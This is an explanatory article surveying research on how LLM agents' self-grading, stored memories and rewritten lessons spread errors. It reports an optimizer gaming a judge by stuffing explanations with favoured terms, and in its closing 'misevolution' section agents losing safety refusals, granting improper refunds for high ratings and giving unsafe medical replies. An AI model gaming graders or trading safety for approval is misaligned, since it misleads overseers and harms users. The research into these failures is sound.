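The judge in this case reasoned correctly from a wrong label, so a better judge wouldn't have helped. The optimizer turned that one bad label into a missing rule, and it also exploited the judge's weaknesses. When a judge favoured certain key terms in explanations, the optimizer had the agent pack every explanation with them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent got no better at finding defects.

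Wahi also tried to improve a judge that rated code quality. Four rewrites of its scoring rules produced no gain. Making it write its reasons before its score, with the rules unchanged, raised exact agreement with the reference scores from 42.6% to 51.9%. These are single runs on small test sets, and a model supplied 39 of the 54 reference scores, so the cases are more informative than the percentages.

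Wahi's main recommendation is to let fixed mechanical checks overrule the judge. These checks can block a rewrite that breaks the output format or includes an instruction to read files the agent shouldn't, but they can't detect a wrong label. The deletion would also have passed a separate test set labeled by the same faulty software.

### Training the grader

If self-grading fails because models grade badly, an obvious response is to train them to grade. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed that as small Qwen models learned to solve mathematics problems, they didn't get correspondingly better at judging their own solutions.

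The researchers then trained the models only to judge solutions. A model wrote solutions, a program compared the answers with a key, and the model earned a reward for correctly predicting whether each solution was right. Every batch contained equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so the model couldn't succeed by approving everything. After this training, the smallest model's accuracy in judging another model's solutions rose from 46% to 62%, and the largest model's from 64% to 70%.

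Models trained only to judge also became better at solving problems, although they had received no reward for it. On six mathematics tests, they averaged 21.7%, 29.5% and 38.4%, in order of size, compared with 20.2%, 28.5% and 38.9% for models trained to solve. The largest model trained to judge used about a quarter as many tokens as its counterpart. Chen, Wang and colleagues attribute this to the model recognizing when a solution needs checking and skipping checks that do nothing.

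So these models can learn to grade themselves better. But the training relies on the same answer key that self-grading was supposed to replace. A developer could train a grader where answers are known and use it where they aren't, and this might work for new mathematics problems that resemble the old ones. Using it to judge whether a dip in sales deserves an investigation is a much bigger step. A grader that is right 70% of the time also makes many mistakes that an optimizer can exploit.

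The method also trains the grader only on errors the model makes some of the time, and not on errors it always makes, where self-grading is weakest. Chen, Wang and colleagues discarded every question on which all of the model's answers were wrong, since such questions usually exceed its ability and teach it little. This is sensible for efficient training, but it also removes the questions on which the model holds a firm misconception.

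Self-grading is more likely to work when checking an answer is a different and easier task than finding it. A study by He and colleagues used a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding the combination takes search, but checking it takes only arithmetic. The models graded themselves during training, and around the 200th update the grades became less accurate as the models began to exploit them. The accuracy of the grades then partly recovered, and the true success rate kept rising throughout.

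Jin and colleagues looked for an equivalent in medical images. When a model's second answer differed from its first, they reduced the disagreement to one visible detail and had a fresh copy of the model look for that detail without seeing either answer. This check rejected 24% of the wrong answers the model had accepted, but also 12% of the right ones.

The database agent can run a simple check of this kind by counting the rows in the orders table before and after the join. If the number has grown, some orders appear more than once. The count comes from the database, so the agent's belief about parcels can't affect it. But the agent still has to think of running the count, and it has little reason to if it is sure every order ships in one parcel.

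## Copying mistakes from past cases placed in the context

The database agent can repeat a faulty join from a stored query without further training, because it reads old queries as examples. Language models first learn to predict how a text continues, and most texts go on much as they began, so a model that reads its own past work tends to produce similar work. This helps when the past work is correct, but it also leads the model to copy mistakes.

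### Errors earlier in the same task

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect with a task that needs almost no reasoning. The model receives a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. Each turn gives it one word, and it must add that word's number to a running total. Nearly every model handled the first turn almost perfectly, but by the 15th turn even the best, a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs.

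A model is less likely to complete a longer run without a mistake, even if its accuracy on each turn stays constant. If it gets each turn right with probability *p*, it completes *t* turns without a mistake with probability *p*ᵗ, which for *p* = 0.99 drops below one half at turn 69. But the accuracy of individual turns also fell as the runs went on. Old mistakes don't automatically make later turns wrong, because a turn counts as right if the model adds the correct number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

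The fall in accuracy could come from the growing length of the text or from what Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning, in which a model's earlier mistakes make new ones more likely. To separate the two, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, chose what share of these were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When every earlier answer was right, models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect, so length alone hardly affected them. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers rose, even in the largest models.

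Thinking models were the exception, as versions of Qwen3 that reason at length before each answer were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all right or all wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to aim for the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. The models also don't see their reasoning from earlier turns, so they approach each turn more independently. Their new reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers. For ordinary models, a prompt to reason in steps did not prevent self-conditioning, and a prompt to check each answer helped only partly. Removing the earlier turns from the context reduced it.

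### The same wrong answer, repeated

*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) found that three commercial models, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, became less accurate when earlier wrong answers were placed in their context. The researchers wrote conversations in which a user asks a question, the model answers it wrongly, and the same exchange repeats without anyone objecting before the user asks one last time. After five wrong answers, accuracy on programming problems fell by an average of 36%. On 43 geometry problems, earlier wrong answers lowered accuracy by 37%.

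Nam and colleagues planted wrong answers in the context of seven smaller open models, which were more likely to fail the more often they saw the mistake. On hard science questions with four options, after ten repetitions, the planted answer made up 75% to 99% of wrong answers, depending on the model, compared with about 33% if the models had chosen among the wrong options at random. The planted answers had been picked at random, so the models were copying mistakes they might never have made themselves. How well a model had done on a question beforehand did little to predict whether it would copy the mistake.

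The effect also occurs on questions without a right answer. The three commercial models rarely departed from their usual position on controversial claims, but they reversed it in 28% of responses when the context showed them taking the opposite side, and in 18% when the user took the opposite side.

These results are consistent with those of Sinha and colleagues, but they narrow the claim that thinking solves the problem. GPT-4.1 doesn't think before it answers, so its failure is what Sinha and colleagues would predict. Gemini 2.5 Pro does think first, and its accuracy still fell, although Nam and colleagues limited it to 2,048 tokens of thinking. The tasks also differ in what the model can copy. In the running-total task, earlier mistakes show a pattern of carelessness, but each turn needs a new answer. In the repeated conversations, the context already contains a finished answer to the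 same question. A model might avoid becoming careless and still accept a specific answer that appears settled. Neither team ran the other's test, so this explanation is a guess.

A case retrieved from memory is closer to the second situation, because it comes with an answer to a similar question.

### Four rules for what to remember

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) followed three agents through long series of tasks. The first writes code to answer clinicians' questions about health records and reads four past cases for each task. The second plans a car's path for the next few seconds and reads one. The third identifies network attacks from traffic features and reads three. All three ran on GPT-4o-mini and began with 100 to 180 stored cases.

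Xiong and colleagues compared four rules for adding new cases. Under the first, the memory never changes. Under the second, the agent stores every attempt. Under the third, a language model decides which attempts to keep, though for the health-records agent this decision was based only on the agent's own signal that it had finished the task. The fourth rule represents a careful human reviewer, whom the researchers simulated by comparing each attempt with the known answer.

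| Rule for adding cases | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed memory | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Store everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Filtering by a model | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Strict filtering | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Strict filtering worked best, and storing every attempt worked worst for every agent, though the difference was negligible for network attacks. A real reviewer would sometimes be wrong, so the strict filter's scores are closer to an upper limit than a forecast. Even this filter checked only results. A health-records attempt passed if its output contained the correct answer, so unsound reasoning could still enter the memory.

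Using a model to filter new cases nearly doubled the health-records agent's accuracy but made the driving agent worse than it was with a fixed memory. A cleaner filter doesn't explain the difference. The health-records agent added about 1,780 cases to its memory but solved only about 750 tasks, so at least 58% of the added cases were wrong. By the same calculation, at least a quarter of the driving agent's added cases were wrong.

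The health-records agent probably gained because its original 100 cases covered so little. A new case with a wrong answer may still contain code that finds the right table, and a larger memory is more likely to hold a close match. The driving agent started with the true paths for 180 situations, so extra cases could help it less and bad ones could do more harm. Adding cases through a filter that misses some errors can therefore be better than adding none, depending on what the agent already has.

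### How much of this is copying

Xiong and colleagues call the underlying behaviour experience-following, meaning that when a new task closely resembles a retrieved one, the agent's output tends to resemble the stored output. For the health-records agent, they compared questions by meaning and programs with a tool for detecting plagiarized code. As the memory grew, the retrieved questions became more similar to the new ones, and the agent's programs became more similar to the retrieved programs.

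This correlation alone is weak evidence of copying. Similar questions often need similar programs, so an agent that never looks at its memory could show the same correlation. The researchers also plotted running averages over the whole series, and two averages that both rise with time will correlate whatever the cause.

A second experiment, on the driving agent, provides stronger evidence. For each task, the agent retrieved the same past cases as before, but Xiong and colleagues replaced the stored paths with the true ones. Only the errors in the examples changed, so they account for any difference in success. The agent did better with the corrected examples from the beginning under every storage rule. When it stored everything or used a model as the filter, the gap widened as the series went on. Error propagation would produce this pattern, because a bad path leads to another bad path, which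 the agent also stores.

With strict filtering, the disadvantage shrank, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent did slightly better with its own paths than with the true ones. Its own successful paths may be easier for it to imitate, although the experiment doesn't test this. In a separate run, the researchers added random noise to the starting memory and stored no new examples. Performance dropped within 500 tasks, so bad examples do harm even when the agent's new errors aren't stored.

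### Deleting cases that mislead

Each time an agent uses a stored case, the result gives evidence of the case's quality. Xiong and colleagues used this evidence to decide which cases to delete. Once the agent has retrieved a case at least about five times, the system averages the scores of the tasks in which it served as an example, and deletes the case if the average is too low. In the database agent's memory, the faulty join would look fine when stored, but repeated wrong totals from later queries would lower its average score.

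| Filter and scorer | Deletion by past results | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known answers | No | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |
| Known answers | Yes | 42.7% | 51.8% | 67.7% |
| Language model | No | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Language model | Yes | 32.0% | 34.0% | 53.1% |

Deleting past cases based on accurate scores helped all three agents, but using a language model's scores instead lowered the network agent's performance by more than seven points. A grader that accepts bad cases can also mark successes as failures, which leads to the deletion of good cases used in those successes.

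A simpler rule deletes cases that the agent has recently retrieved rarely or not at all. It shrank the memories by 60% to 85% and never lowered performance by more than 1.5 points, so most stored cases contributed little. The rule saves space but doesn't target errors, since it can keep a wrong case that the agent retrieves often.

Under strict filtering, every deleted case had already passed the answer check. Many closely resembled the new questions but led to quite different outputs, so they were poor examples even though their answers were right. In the July 2026 version of the study, Xiong and colleagues warn that such cases can mislead as well as fail to help. They describe the results of later tasks as free quality labels for stored memories, but this is true only where something already checks those results.

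### Accurate memories that still mislead

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) built *MemTrapBench* to study this failure on its own. In one of its puzzles, the player combines four numbers to reach 24. The memory holds correct solutions that use only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The new numbers, 4, 1, 1 and 1, need a factorial (4! × 1 × 1 × 1 = 24). Google's Gemini 3 Flash found this solution without the memory, but with the memory it kept trying the four basic operations and failed.

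The test has 1,050 cases. In 350, an old strategy no longer works. In another 350, the user has moved on to a new task, but the history still contains the old task's rules, such as a strict file format when the new request needs only a number. In 150, a user has harshly criticized an answer that was wrong for one patient but would be right for the next. The other 200 contain planted false statements about safety, so they don't test accurate memories.

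Without those 200 cases, Gemini 3 Flash with no memory averages 81.6% across the three categories. Its average drops to 53.6% when it is given the full history and to 71.7% with the best of four specialized memory systems. A 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 falls from 78.7% to between 64.8% and 72.7%. Another language model assigns the scores, which combine correctness, format, relevance and efficiency.

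Extra text in the context doesn't explain the losses. On a subset of the cases about changed tasks, the average score was 92.3% without memory, 94.4% with a history from which Wang and colleagues had removed the trap, and 31.1% with the trap. In the cases about criticism, they removed only the abuse and kept the medical facts, which raised the share of correct answers from 66% to 91%. The user's reaction to those facts had changed how the model applied them.

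Wang and colleagues designed every case so that the memory would tend to lead the model into a mistake. The scores therefore don't indicate how often accurate memories mislead in ordinary use. GPT-5.4 wrote the histories, so they are not records of an agent's real work. *The Memory Trap* (2026) provides some evidence about agents' own records, reporting that notes agents wrote during harmless sessions, and raw transcripts of those sessions, led to unreliable behaviour in later situations where the records no longer applied.

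### Reading a memory without obeying it

Wang and colleagues reduced the damage with a prompt that describes the risks and tells the model to check whether a memory still applies. The prompt raised Gemini's scores by 11 to 15 points and Qwen's by 3 to 4, with no loss on a standard memory test. But it lists the same four kinds of trap as the test where scores rose, so it may help less with other kinds.

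In *The Compliance Trap*, Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026) gave web-browsing agents notes that recommended a plausible but wrong course of action. Depending on the model, the agent's first action followed the note 63% to 72% of the time. When it did, the success rate was only 17% to 31%, so the most capable agents had the most to lose. On tasks where they followed the note, one agent's success rate fell from 49% to 24%, while the weakest agent's fell only from 23% to 21%. A general warning can make a model distrust good memories too. A warning to verify the note before acting reduced the harm from wrong notes by 17 points for one agent, but it also reduced the benefit from helpful notes by 11 points.

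The agent did better when it first tried a task without its memory and read the memory only if that attempt failed. With helpful notes, this raised one agent's success rate from 40.3% to 50.6%, while reading the notes every time raised it only to 41.6%. The first attempt can't copy a stored mistake because the agent hasn't seen it. But the policy depends on knowing when an attempt has failed, so the database agent would not retry a query whose wrong total looked plausible.

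### Training models to catch errors

A developer could instead train a model to notice mistakes in its context. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, using three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The tasks were multiplying four-digit numbers and solving small Sudoku puzzles. The training had four parts:

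1. Collect correct worked solutions, and leave 80% of them unchanged.
2. In the remaining 20%, insert between one and four wrong steps.
3. After each wrong step, add a sentence admitting the mistake, followed by the correct step.
4. Train the model on all the solutions, but leave the wrong steps out of the training signal so that it doesn't learn to write them.

To test the result, the researchers cut off solutions just after the first error and let the model continue. Some of these errors were artificial. Others came from a copy of the model trained only on correct solutions, so they were mistakes the model was already prone to make.

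The models usually flagged the artificial errors but missed the natural ones. On Sudoku, the Qwen model flagged 94% of artificial errors but 8% of natural ones. On multiplication, it flagged 78% of natural errors but corrected only 40%. When a model flagged an error but didn't fix it, it almost always repeated the wrong step. Final accuracy rose by less than five points on multiplication, and by about ten points on Sudoku for two of the three models.

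The artificial errors were fairly realistic. For multiplication, at least 95% of a sample of natural errors appeared, digit for digit, among 10,000 artificial ones generated for the same step. Wu and colleagues conclude that the context in which an error occurs matters. A random error usually falls on a step the model would have got right, so it stands out. But natural errors occur where the model is likely to produce the wrong step, and it is still likely to do so when it tries again.

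Nam and colleagues had more success with a different goal, using reinforcement learning to reward small models for answering correctly after conversations that contained planted mistakes. After three wrong answers in the context, a two-billion-parameter model scored 3.5% on the four-option science questions, far below the 25% expected from guessing, because it kept repeating the planted answer. Its score was 4.0% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 33.8% after training with planted mistakes. A four-billion-parameter model hardly improved on the same questions, but on a test of reasoning about other people's thoughts, it scored about 25 points higher than it did after ordinary training.

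This training mostly restored what the models could do without the bad context. It didn't reliably help them correct their own wrong answers over successive attempts, perhaps because they lacked the ability to solve those problems. Both studies trained only small models, so larger ones may learn more from planted mistakes. On this evidence, a developer who trained the database agent on randomly broken queries could expect it to reject many of those, but not necessarily its own faulty join.

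## Lessons that go wrong as they are rewritten

An agent that retrieves a past case can compare its details with the current task. Consolidation turns past cases into general lessons, and an agent that reads only the lessons can't see what they left out. In many systems, a language model also rewrites the lessons after every task or small batch of tasks, using the current lessons and the newest traces. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* that memories revised this way often help at first and then get worse. Some made the agent perform worse than it did with no memory, even when the traces behind them were correct.

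### Three faults

Much of the evidence comes from a stream of coloured-grid puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI. A program generates them from six families, each with its own rule, so the researchers could see which puzzles a model had combined into one lesson. When they forced the model to write lessons after every eight puzzles, it often merged cases from different families. *Useful memories become faulty when continuously updated by LLMs*, Zhang's web page about the study, reproduces one of these lessons. It starts as advice for puzzles in which a frame encloses some of the objects, but then adds two steps from other families, matching objects by shape and recolouring a centre cell, so no family uses the whole procedure. The model could tell the families apart when it had time. When it was free to keep raw examples, its store came to cover all six families, but only after 568 puzzles.

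The second fault is dropping the conditions under which a lesson holds. One agent in simulated science experiments wrote that a lighter, fire or oven may be necessary to change the state of a substance. This advice works for melting but is wrong for freezing. The database agent's rule to always exclude refunded orders has the same fault. Sharing one memory among many kinds of task makes the problem worse. Over a sequence of 15 kinds of experiment, an agent that consolidated lessons from all its tasks together accumulated overgeneral lessons about five times as fast as one that wrote fresh lessons for each kind. A language model labelled which lessons were overgeneral.

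Lessons can also overfit to a narrow stream of cases. After repeated consolidation on puzzles from a single family, a model still solved exact repeats but failed on slight variations. Zhang's own example of overfitting is less clear, because the lesson became too vague to use, which is nearly the opposite fault. After one round, the lesson mentioned finding the largest size. After 50 rounds, it advised finding the maximum of some "derived per-object numeric attribute", without naming the attribute.

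### Lessons from correct solutions

Lessons can go wrong as a model rewrites them, even when they are based on correct solutions. Zhang and colleagues took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without any memory and gave it the correct solution to each. The model went through the set repeatedly, updating its lessons after every puzzle. When it then attempted the same puzzles with its lessons in the prompt, its accuracy fell from 100% to 54%. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the share it failed, but the detailed results show that this is the share it solved.) When the model instead wrote its lessons from all 19 solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle.

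In the feedback model of Asadolahi and colleagues, a filter with zero leniency keeps the share of wrong entries at zero. In this case, though, every stored solution was already right, so a stricter filter could not have helped. The errors arose after filtering, when the AI model turned solutions into lessons.

Ten repetitions of the experiment gave a less tidy picture. Accuracy on the 19 puzzles averaged 55.8% when the model updated its lessons one puzzle at a time, and 70.0% when it wrote them all at once, so writing them in one pass did harm too. The starting score of 100% was also partly luck, because the researchers had picked puzzles the model happened to solve. They therefore widened the set to the 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory in at least half of ten runs:

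| Memory | Accuracy on a single attempt | Solved within ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 of 33 |
| After one pass of consolidation | 55.1% | 22 of 33 |
| After ten passes | 38.5% | 20 of 33 |

The first row still benefits from selection, since the researchers chose the puzzles by those results. But selection can't explain the fall of nearly 17 points between the first pass and the tenth, or the figures in the last column. Even if the model's true chance of solving a puzzle were only 30%, it would fail all ten tries just 3% of the time, yet after one pass it failed all ten tries on a third of the puzzles.

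Average accuracy barely changed after that first pass, even though the model could no longer solve 11 of the puzzles. It must therefore have solved the other 22 about 83% of the time. Its lessons helped with most puzzles but kept it from solving the rest, and a developer who looked only at average accuracy would have missed this.

### Which part of the update does the damage

Zhang argues that the model generates new text at each update, then treats that text as fact in the next one. Specific details, such as which colour or which container, are the hardest to predict from the rest of the text, so they are the most likely to be lost. The lessons drift toward the model's general pattern for a good lesson. This resembles the loss of rare phrases in model collapse, and keeping the original traces would serve the same purpose as keeping real data does there. The explanation is plausible, but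 the experiments didn't follow individual facts from one update to the next.

They did separate the effects of different kinds of update. GPT-5.4 received correct solutions one at a time for 400 steps, under rules that limited what it could read or change. The researchers then tested it on 50 new puzzles from the same families:

| What the model could do at each update | Accuracy on new puzzles |
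|---|---|
| No memory | 38.6% |
| Revise existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Read existing lessons, but only add new ones | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Add lessons without seeing existing ones | 70.0% |
| Keep the solutions and write no lessons | 76.6% |

Some information disappears as soon as the model writes a lesson, which explains the gap between the last two rows. With one puzzle per update, most of the damage seems to come from old lessons influencing the new ones. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, letting the model add lessons but not edit them raised the score by about 7 points, no more than the typical variation between runs. Hiding the old lessons as well raised it by another 20. These results don't clearly support their claim that editing in place is the most damaging step.

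Hiding old lessons from the model is impractical because it then writes the same lesson again and again. With eight puzzles per update, hiding them didn't help, and the memory eventually became too long for the model's context. Waiting longer between updates is easier. When the model was given 32 solutions at a time and could revise its lessons, accuracy was 59.0% instead of 43.2%, probably because a larger batch makes it easier to tell which puzzles belong together.

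### Agents in charge of their own memory

A stronger model with full control of its memory might avoid these faults. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a coding agent that could inspect, revise and delete its notes as it wished, running on four models at their highest reasoning settings:

| Model | No memory | Peak | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
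| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models improved and then declined. According to the paper's caption, every model fell to its no-memory level or below, but Claude Sonnet 5 finished eight points above it. Some decline from a peak is expected, because the peak is the best of several noisy scores, and on 50 puzzles ten points is only five puzzles. Comparing each model's final score with its no-memory score is more reliable. By that measure, 400 steps of experience helped one model, made no difference to another and hurt two, including the strongest.

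Prompt length doesn't explain the losses, since padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens with other puzzles lowered accuracy by less than four points. An automatic prompt optimiser recovered part of the lost accuracy, but it did so with instructions to distrust the memory.

On simulated household chores, raw traces helped more than lessons distilled from them. GPT-5.4 mini succeeded 52% of the time without memory, between 57% and 75% with lessons from three systems, and 91% with its raw traces in the prompt. On tasks that involve operating apps, however, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 74% with lessons from one system and at most 70% with any selection of raw traces.

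### How an error outlives its lesson

Suppose the database agent has a faulty rule to find an order's destination by joining orders to shipments. It follows the rule in 20 queries and stores a record of each. Someone then notices the error and deletes the rule. At the next consolidation, the model reads the 20 stored queries, which all use the faulty join, and writes the rule again.

*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) uses the term "error reproduction" for an error that reappears in a new lesson because the old lesson shaped the records from which the new one was drawn. Error propagation is more direct because the agent retrieves or trains on the stored error itself. The distinction matters for repairs because deleting a lesson leaves the records it influenced unchanged.

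One proposed remedy is to keep records of past tasks and their outcomes, but not lessons drawn from them. For each new task, the agent retrieves records of similar tasks. It can read them as they are or have the model turn them into guidance: actions to imitate, a plan, or mistakes to avoid. The agent chooses among these options based on how well each has worked on similar tasks, and discards any guidance after use.

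Wang and colleagues tested this design with three open models in simulated household chores, online shopping and science experiments. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks and then attempted new ones. The average success rate was 59.9% when the agent discarded its lessons after use, 53.5% when it kept and read only raw episodes, and 49.0% when it retrieved stored lessons. An agent that retrieved both episodes and lessons scored 49.3%, so adding stored lessons to the episodes lowered average success by 4.2 percentage points.

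The discarding agent had other advantages, such as guidance written for the task at hand. A narrower comparison used the same temporary guidance in both versions and changed only whether the agent stored it afterwards:

| Model and task | Lessons discarded | Lessons stored |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, household chores | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout, shopping | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household chores | 96.0% | 92.7% |
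| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Storing the lessons lowered success in all four settings, and much more for Llama, the weaker model. This is good evidence that stored lessons did harm, but not that error reproduction was the cause. Stored lessons also take up space in a limited prompt that could have held more records, and a lesson written for one task may suit the next one badly. The direct evidence for reproduction is an audit of the lessons' ancestry, which found only correlations. Discarding lessons also doesn't completely break the feedback loop, because temporary guidance still shapes what the agent does, and the record of what it did goes into memory.

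### The case for keeping lessons

Raw histories grow without limit. An agent that has completed 50,000 tasks can't read all its traces before the next task, and if it retrieves only a few, it may miss a pattern that runs through hundreds. Zhang and colleagues accept that episodes alone won't be enough in the long term and that agents will eventually need some form of abstraction.

Even poor lessons can be better than none. Across the nine combinations of model and environment that Wang and colleagues tested, agents without memory averaged about 41%, eight points below those with stored lessons. Good lessons can help considerably. In a smaller experiment with 30 app tasks, the researchers had GPT-5.5 write matched pairs of skills, one with a correct procedure and one with an incorrect one. Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded on 23% of the tasks with no skills, 40% with the correct skills and 20% with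 the incorrect ones.

Good lessons are hard to tell from bad ones, and a single bad entry can cause much of the damage. Zhang and colleagues improved one shopping agent by removing a workflow that kept it clicking through pages of results when it should have bought something. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 review each new lesson before it entered a shopping agent's memory, and the agent's success rate rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But when they gave the approved lessons to the agent that normally discards its guidance, its success rate fell from 56.0% to 44.0%. Neither comparison includes error estimates, but they suggest that a lesson can pass review and improve a weak memory, yet interfere with a better way of using experience.

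### Testing lessons before storing them

A stricter approach is to store a lesson only after trying to prove it wrong. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, built a system that does this. It requires every candidate lesson to state when it applies, what the agent should do differently, what result to expect and how a program can check that result. The system then proceeds as follows:

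1. Add the lesson temporarily, and compare the agent's scores with and without it.
2. Run the comparison on 8 tasks where the lesson should help, 16 chosen to expose mistakes in it, and 16 that the agent already solves.
3. Store the lesson if it raises the average score on the first group by at least 3 percentage points, fails on at most 5% of the second and lowers the average on the third by at most 1 point.
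4. If the lesson helps but its failures share a recognisable condition, narrow its scope once and test it again. Otherwise, reject it.

One candidate lesson was to edit the existing calendar event whenever a user mentioned rescheduling. It helped on the target tasks but failed 3 of the 16 tests designed to break it, because it also applied when the user wanted a second event or a cancellation. After these failures, the system added the missing condition, limiting the rule to requests to change the time of exactly one matching event. This reduced the gain from 10.4 to 7.6 points but eliminated the failures.

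In one run, the system stored 104 of 380 candidate lessons. It would have stored another 101 if it had checked only whether a lesson helped enough on its target tasks, but those lessons failed an average of 23% of the tests designed to break them.

Tang and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. In the full system, 3.6% of stored lessons were harmful on separate tasks, and the success rate on a set of web-browsing tasks was 39.8%. Without the tests designed to break lessons, the share of harmful lessons rose to 10.6% and success fell to 37.4%. When a language model judged the results instead of a program, the figures were 9.4% and 36.7%. The tests therefore kept out many harmful lessons, though their effect on overall success was modest.

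Sixteen tests are a small sample. A single failure is a 6.25% failure rate, so in practice a lesson must pass all 16, but a lesson that fails 17% of the time would still pass them all about once in 20 attempts. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5% would take about 59 passes in a row. Tang and colleagues prove a guarantee for a more cautious version of the rule, which allows for chance and uses fresh tests for the final decision, but the guarantee covers only the kinds of cases that the test generator produces.

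This limit matters most when past experience is narrow. If every past order shipped in one parcel, tests built from past tasks will contain no order with two parcels, and the faulty join will pass them all. The method also cannot test lessons about questions that no program can check, such as whether a dip in sales is worth investigating.

### Training models to write better memories

Another option is to train the model that does the rewriting. *KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) uses small agents that rewrite a summary of their progress after every step of a task. In one recorded episode, the agent wrote that it was in a bathroom with a pot that held an unknown substance. It then observed that it was in a kitchen and the pot was empty. The next summary corrected the room but kept the substance in the pot, as did several later ones, even though the agent repeatedly observed that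 the pot was empty. Later summaries made the claim vaguer and then dropped it without ever correcting it. The mistake about the room also came back after the agent had fixed it.

Choi and colleagues compared four additions to ordinary training on example behaviour. One trained the model to predict a label related to reward, and another to predict what would come next in the task. A third matched the model's internal representation of a summary to that of a reference summary. The last made its updates less sensitive to changes in the previous summary. The table gives the results of a three-billion-parameter Llama model on unfamiliar tasks:

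| Training | Science score | Household success |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 45.2 | 92.5% |
| Predict reward | 49.0 | 95.5% |
| Predict what comes next | 44.5 | 91.8% |
| Match a reference summary | 40.9 | 90.3% |
| Reduce sensitivity to the old summary | 48.6 | 94.8% |
| All four | 47.7 | 91.8% |

Predicting reward worked best, and it stayed ahead after further reinforcement learning. The differences are small (three points on the household test is four tasks out of 134), and the results come from a single random seed. Matching a good summary made the agent worse. A summary can be close to the reference in overall meaning and still get a detail wrong, such as what is in the pot.

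These scores don't establish that training made the memories more accurate, because the same weights wrote the summaries and chose the actions, and the agents may simply have learned to act better. The episode with the pot came from an agent without any of the four additions, and Choi and colleagues selected it afterwards as an illustration. They didn't measure whether the additions made such errors less persistent. Reducing the model's sensitivity to its old summary is the most direct attempt to make them less persistent, but it may also cause the model to forget things that were true.

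## Errors about permission and safety

An agent can complete every task correctly and still learn something it shouldn't. Suppose a manager asks the database agent for another team's salaries, the agent runs a correct query, and the manager gives it a top rating. The manager had no right to see the salaries, but no check of the answer will reveal this error, because the SQL and reasoning in the stored case are correct.

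Such errors can spread because breaking a rule often pleases the person who rates the result. For example, a customer-service agent might start by granting 10% of the refund requests it should refuse. Customers might rate 95% of these refunds highly, but only 40% of the refusals. If the agent stores only the highly rated cases and then copies their mix of refunds and refusals, it will grant 21% of such requests after one round, 39% after two and 60% after three. Rad and colleagues' rule predicts that errors take over when a filter's leniency is higher than its sensitivity, as it is here.

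### Misevolution

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that unintentionally makes an agent harmful. They tested several ways this can happen, including through training and memory.

To study the training route, researchers compared models before and after self-training. Some of the models had learned by inventing programming tasks and solving them. All the models became less safe on standard tests, although the self-generated data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Two models were tested every ten steps over 200 training steps, and their safety declined gradually. An agent trained to operate a computer stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing websites. The simplest explanation is forgetting, since the training rewarded solved tasks and did nothing to maintain refusals. Extra safety training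 afterwards raised one model's share of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

In a test of learning through memory, a coding agent worked through software-repair problems for three rounds and distilled strategies from them. Adding these strategies to its prompt lowered its refusal rate for harmful code requests from 99.4% to 54.4%. Telling the agent to treat its memories as reference material raised the rate to 66.9%. The baseline was an empty memory, so the drop could have come from what the strategies taught, from putting any coding advice before the request, or from both.

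Shao and colleagues also simulated 100 rounds of customer service, giving the agent ten test queries after every ten rounds. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 60, when its safety collapsed. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund request between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating, after which it associated refunds with high ratings. One rewarded shortcut can evidently be enough to cause such a collapse, though a single run is too little evidence to tell how often this happens.

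Their larger memory test used 40 hand-written cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each contained a history of past actions and ratings, followed by a new request. In one medical case, the agent only reassured a user with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breathing. None of the seven models behaved unsafely without the histories, but with them the models did so in 71.8% of cases on average. The average was 51.4% when the prompt described the memories as reference material.

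Researchers at the same laboratory repeated this test on 11 newer models. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved safely in every case. The table averages the unsafe responses of the other ten models:

| Scenario | No memory | With memory | With memory and a safety reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 53% | 89% | 59% |
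| Customer service | 1% | 98% | 88% |
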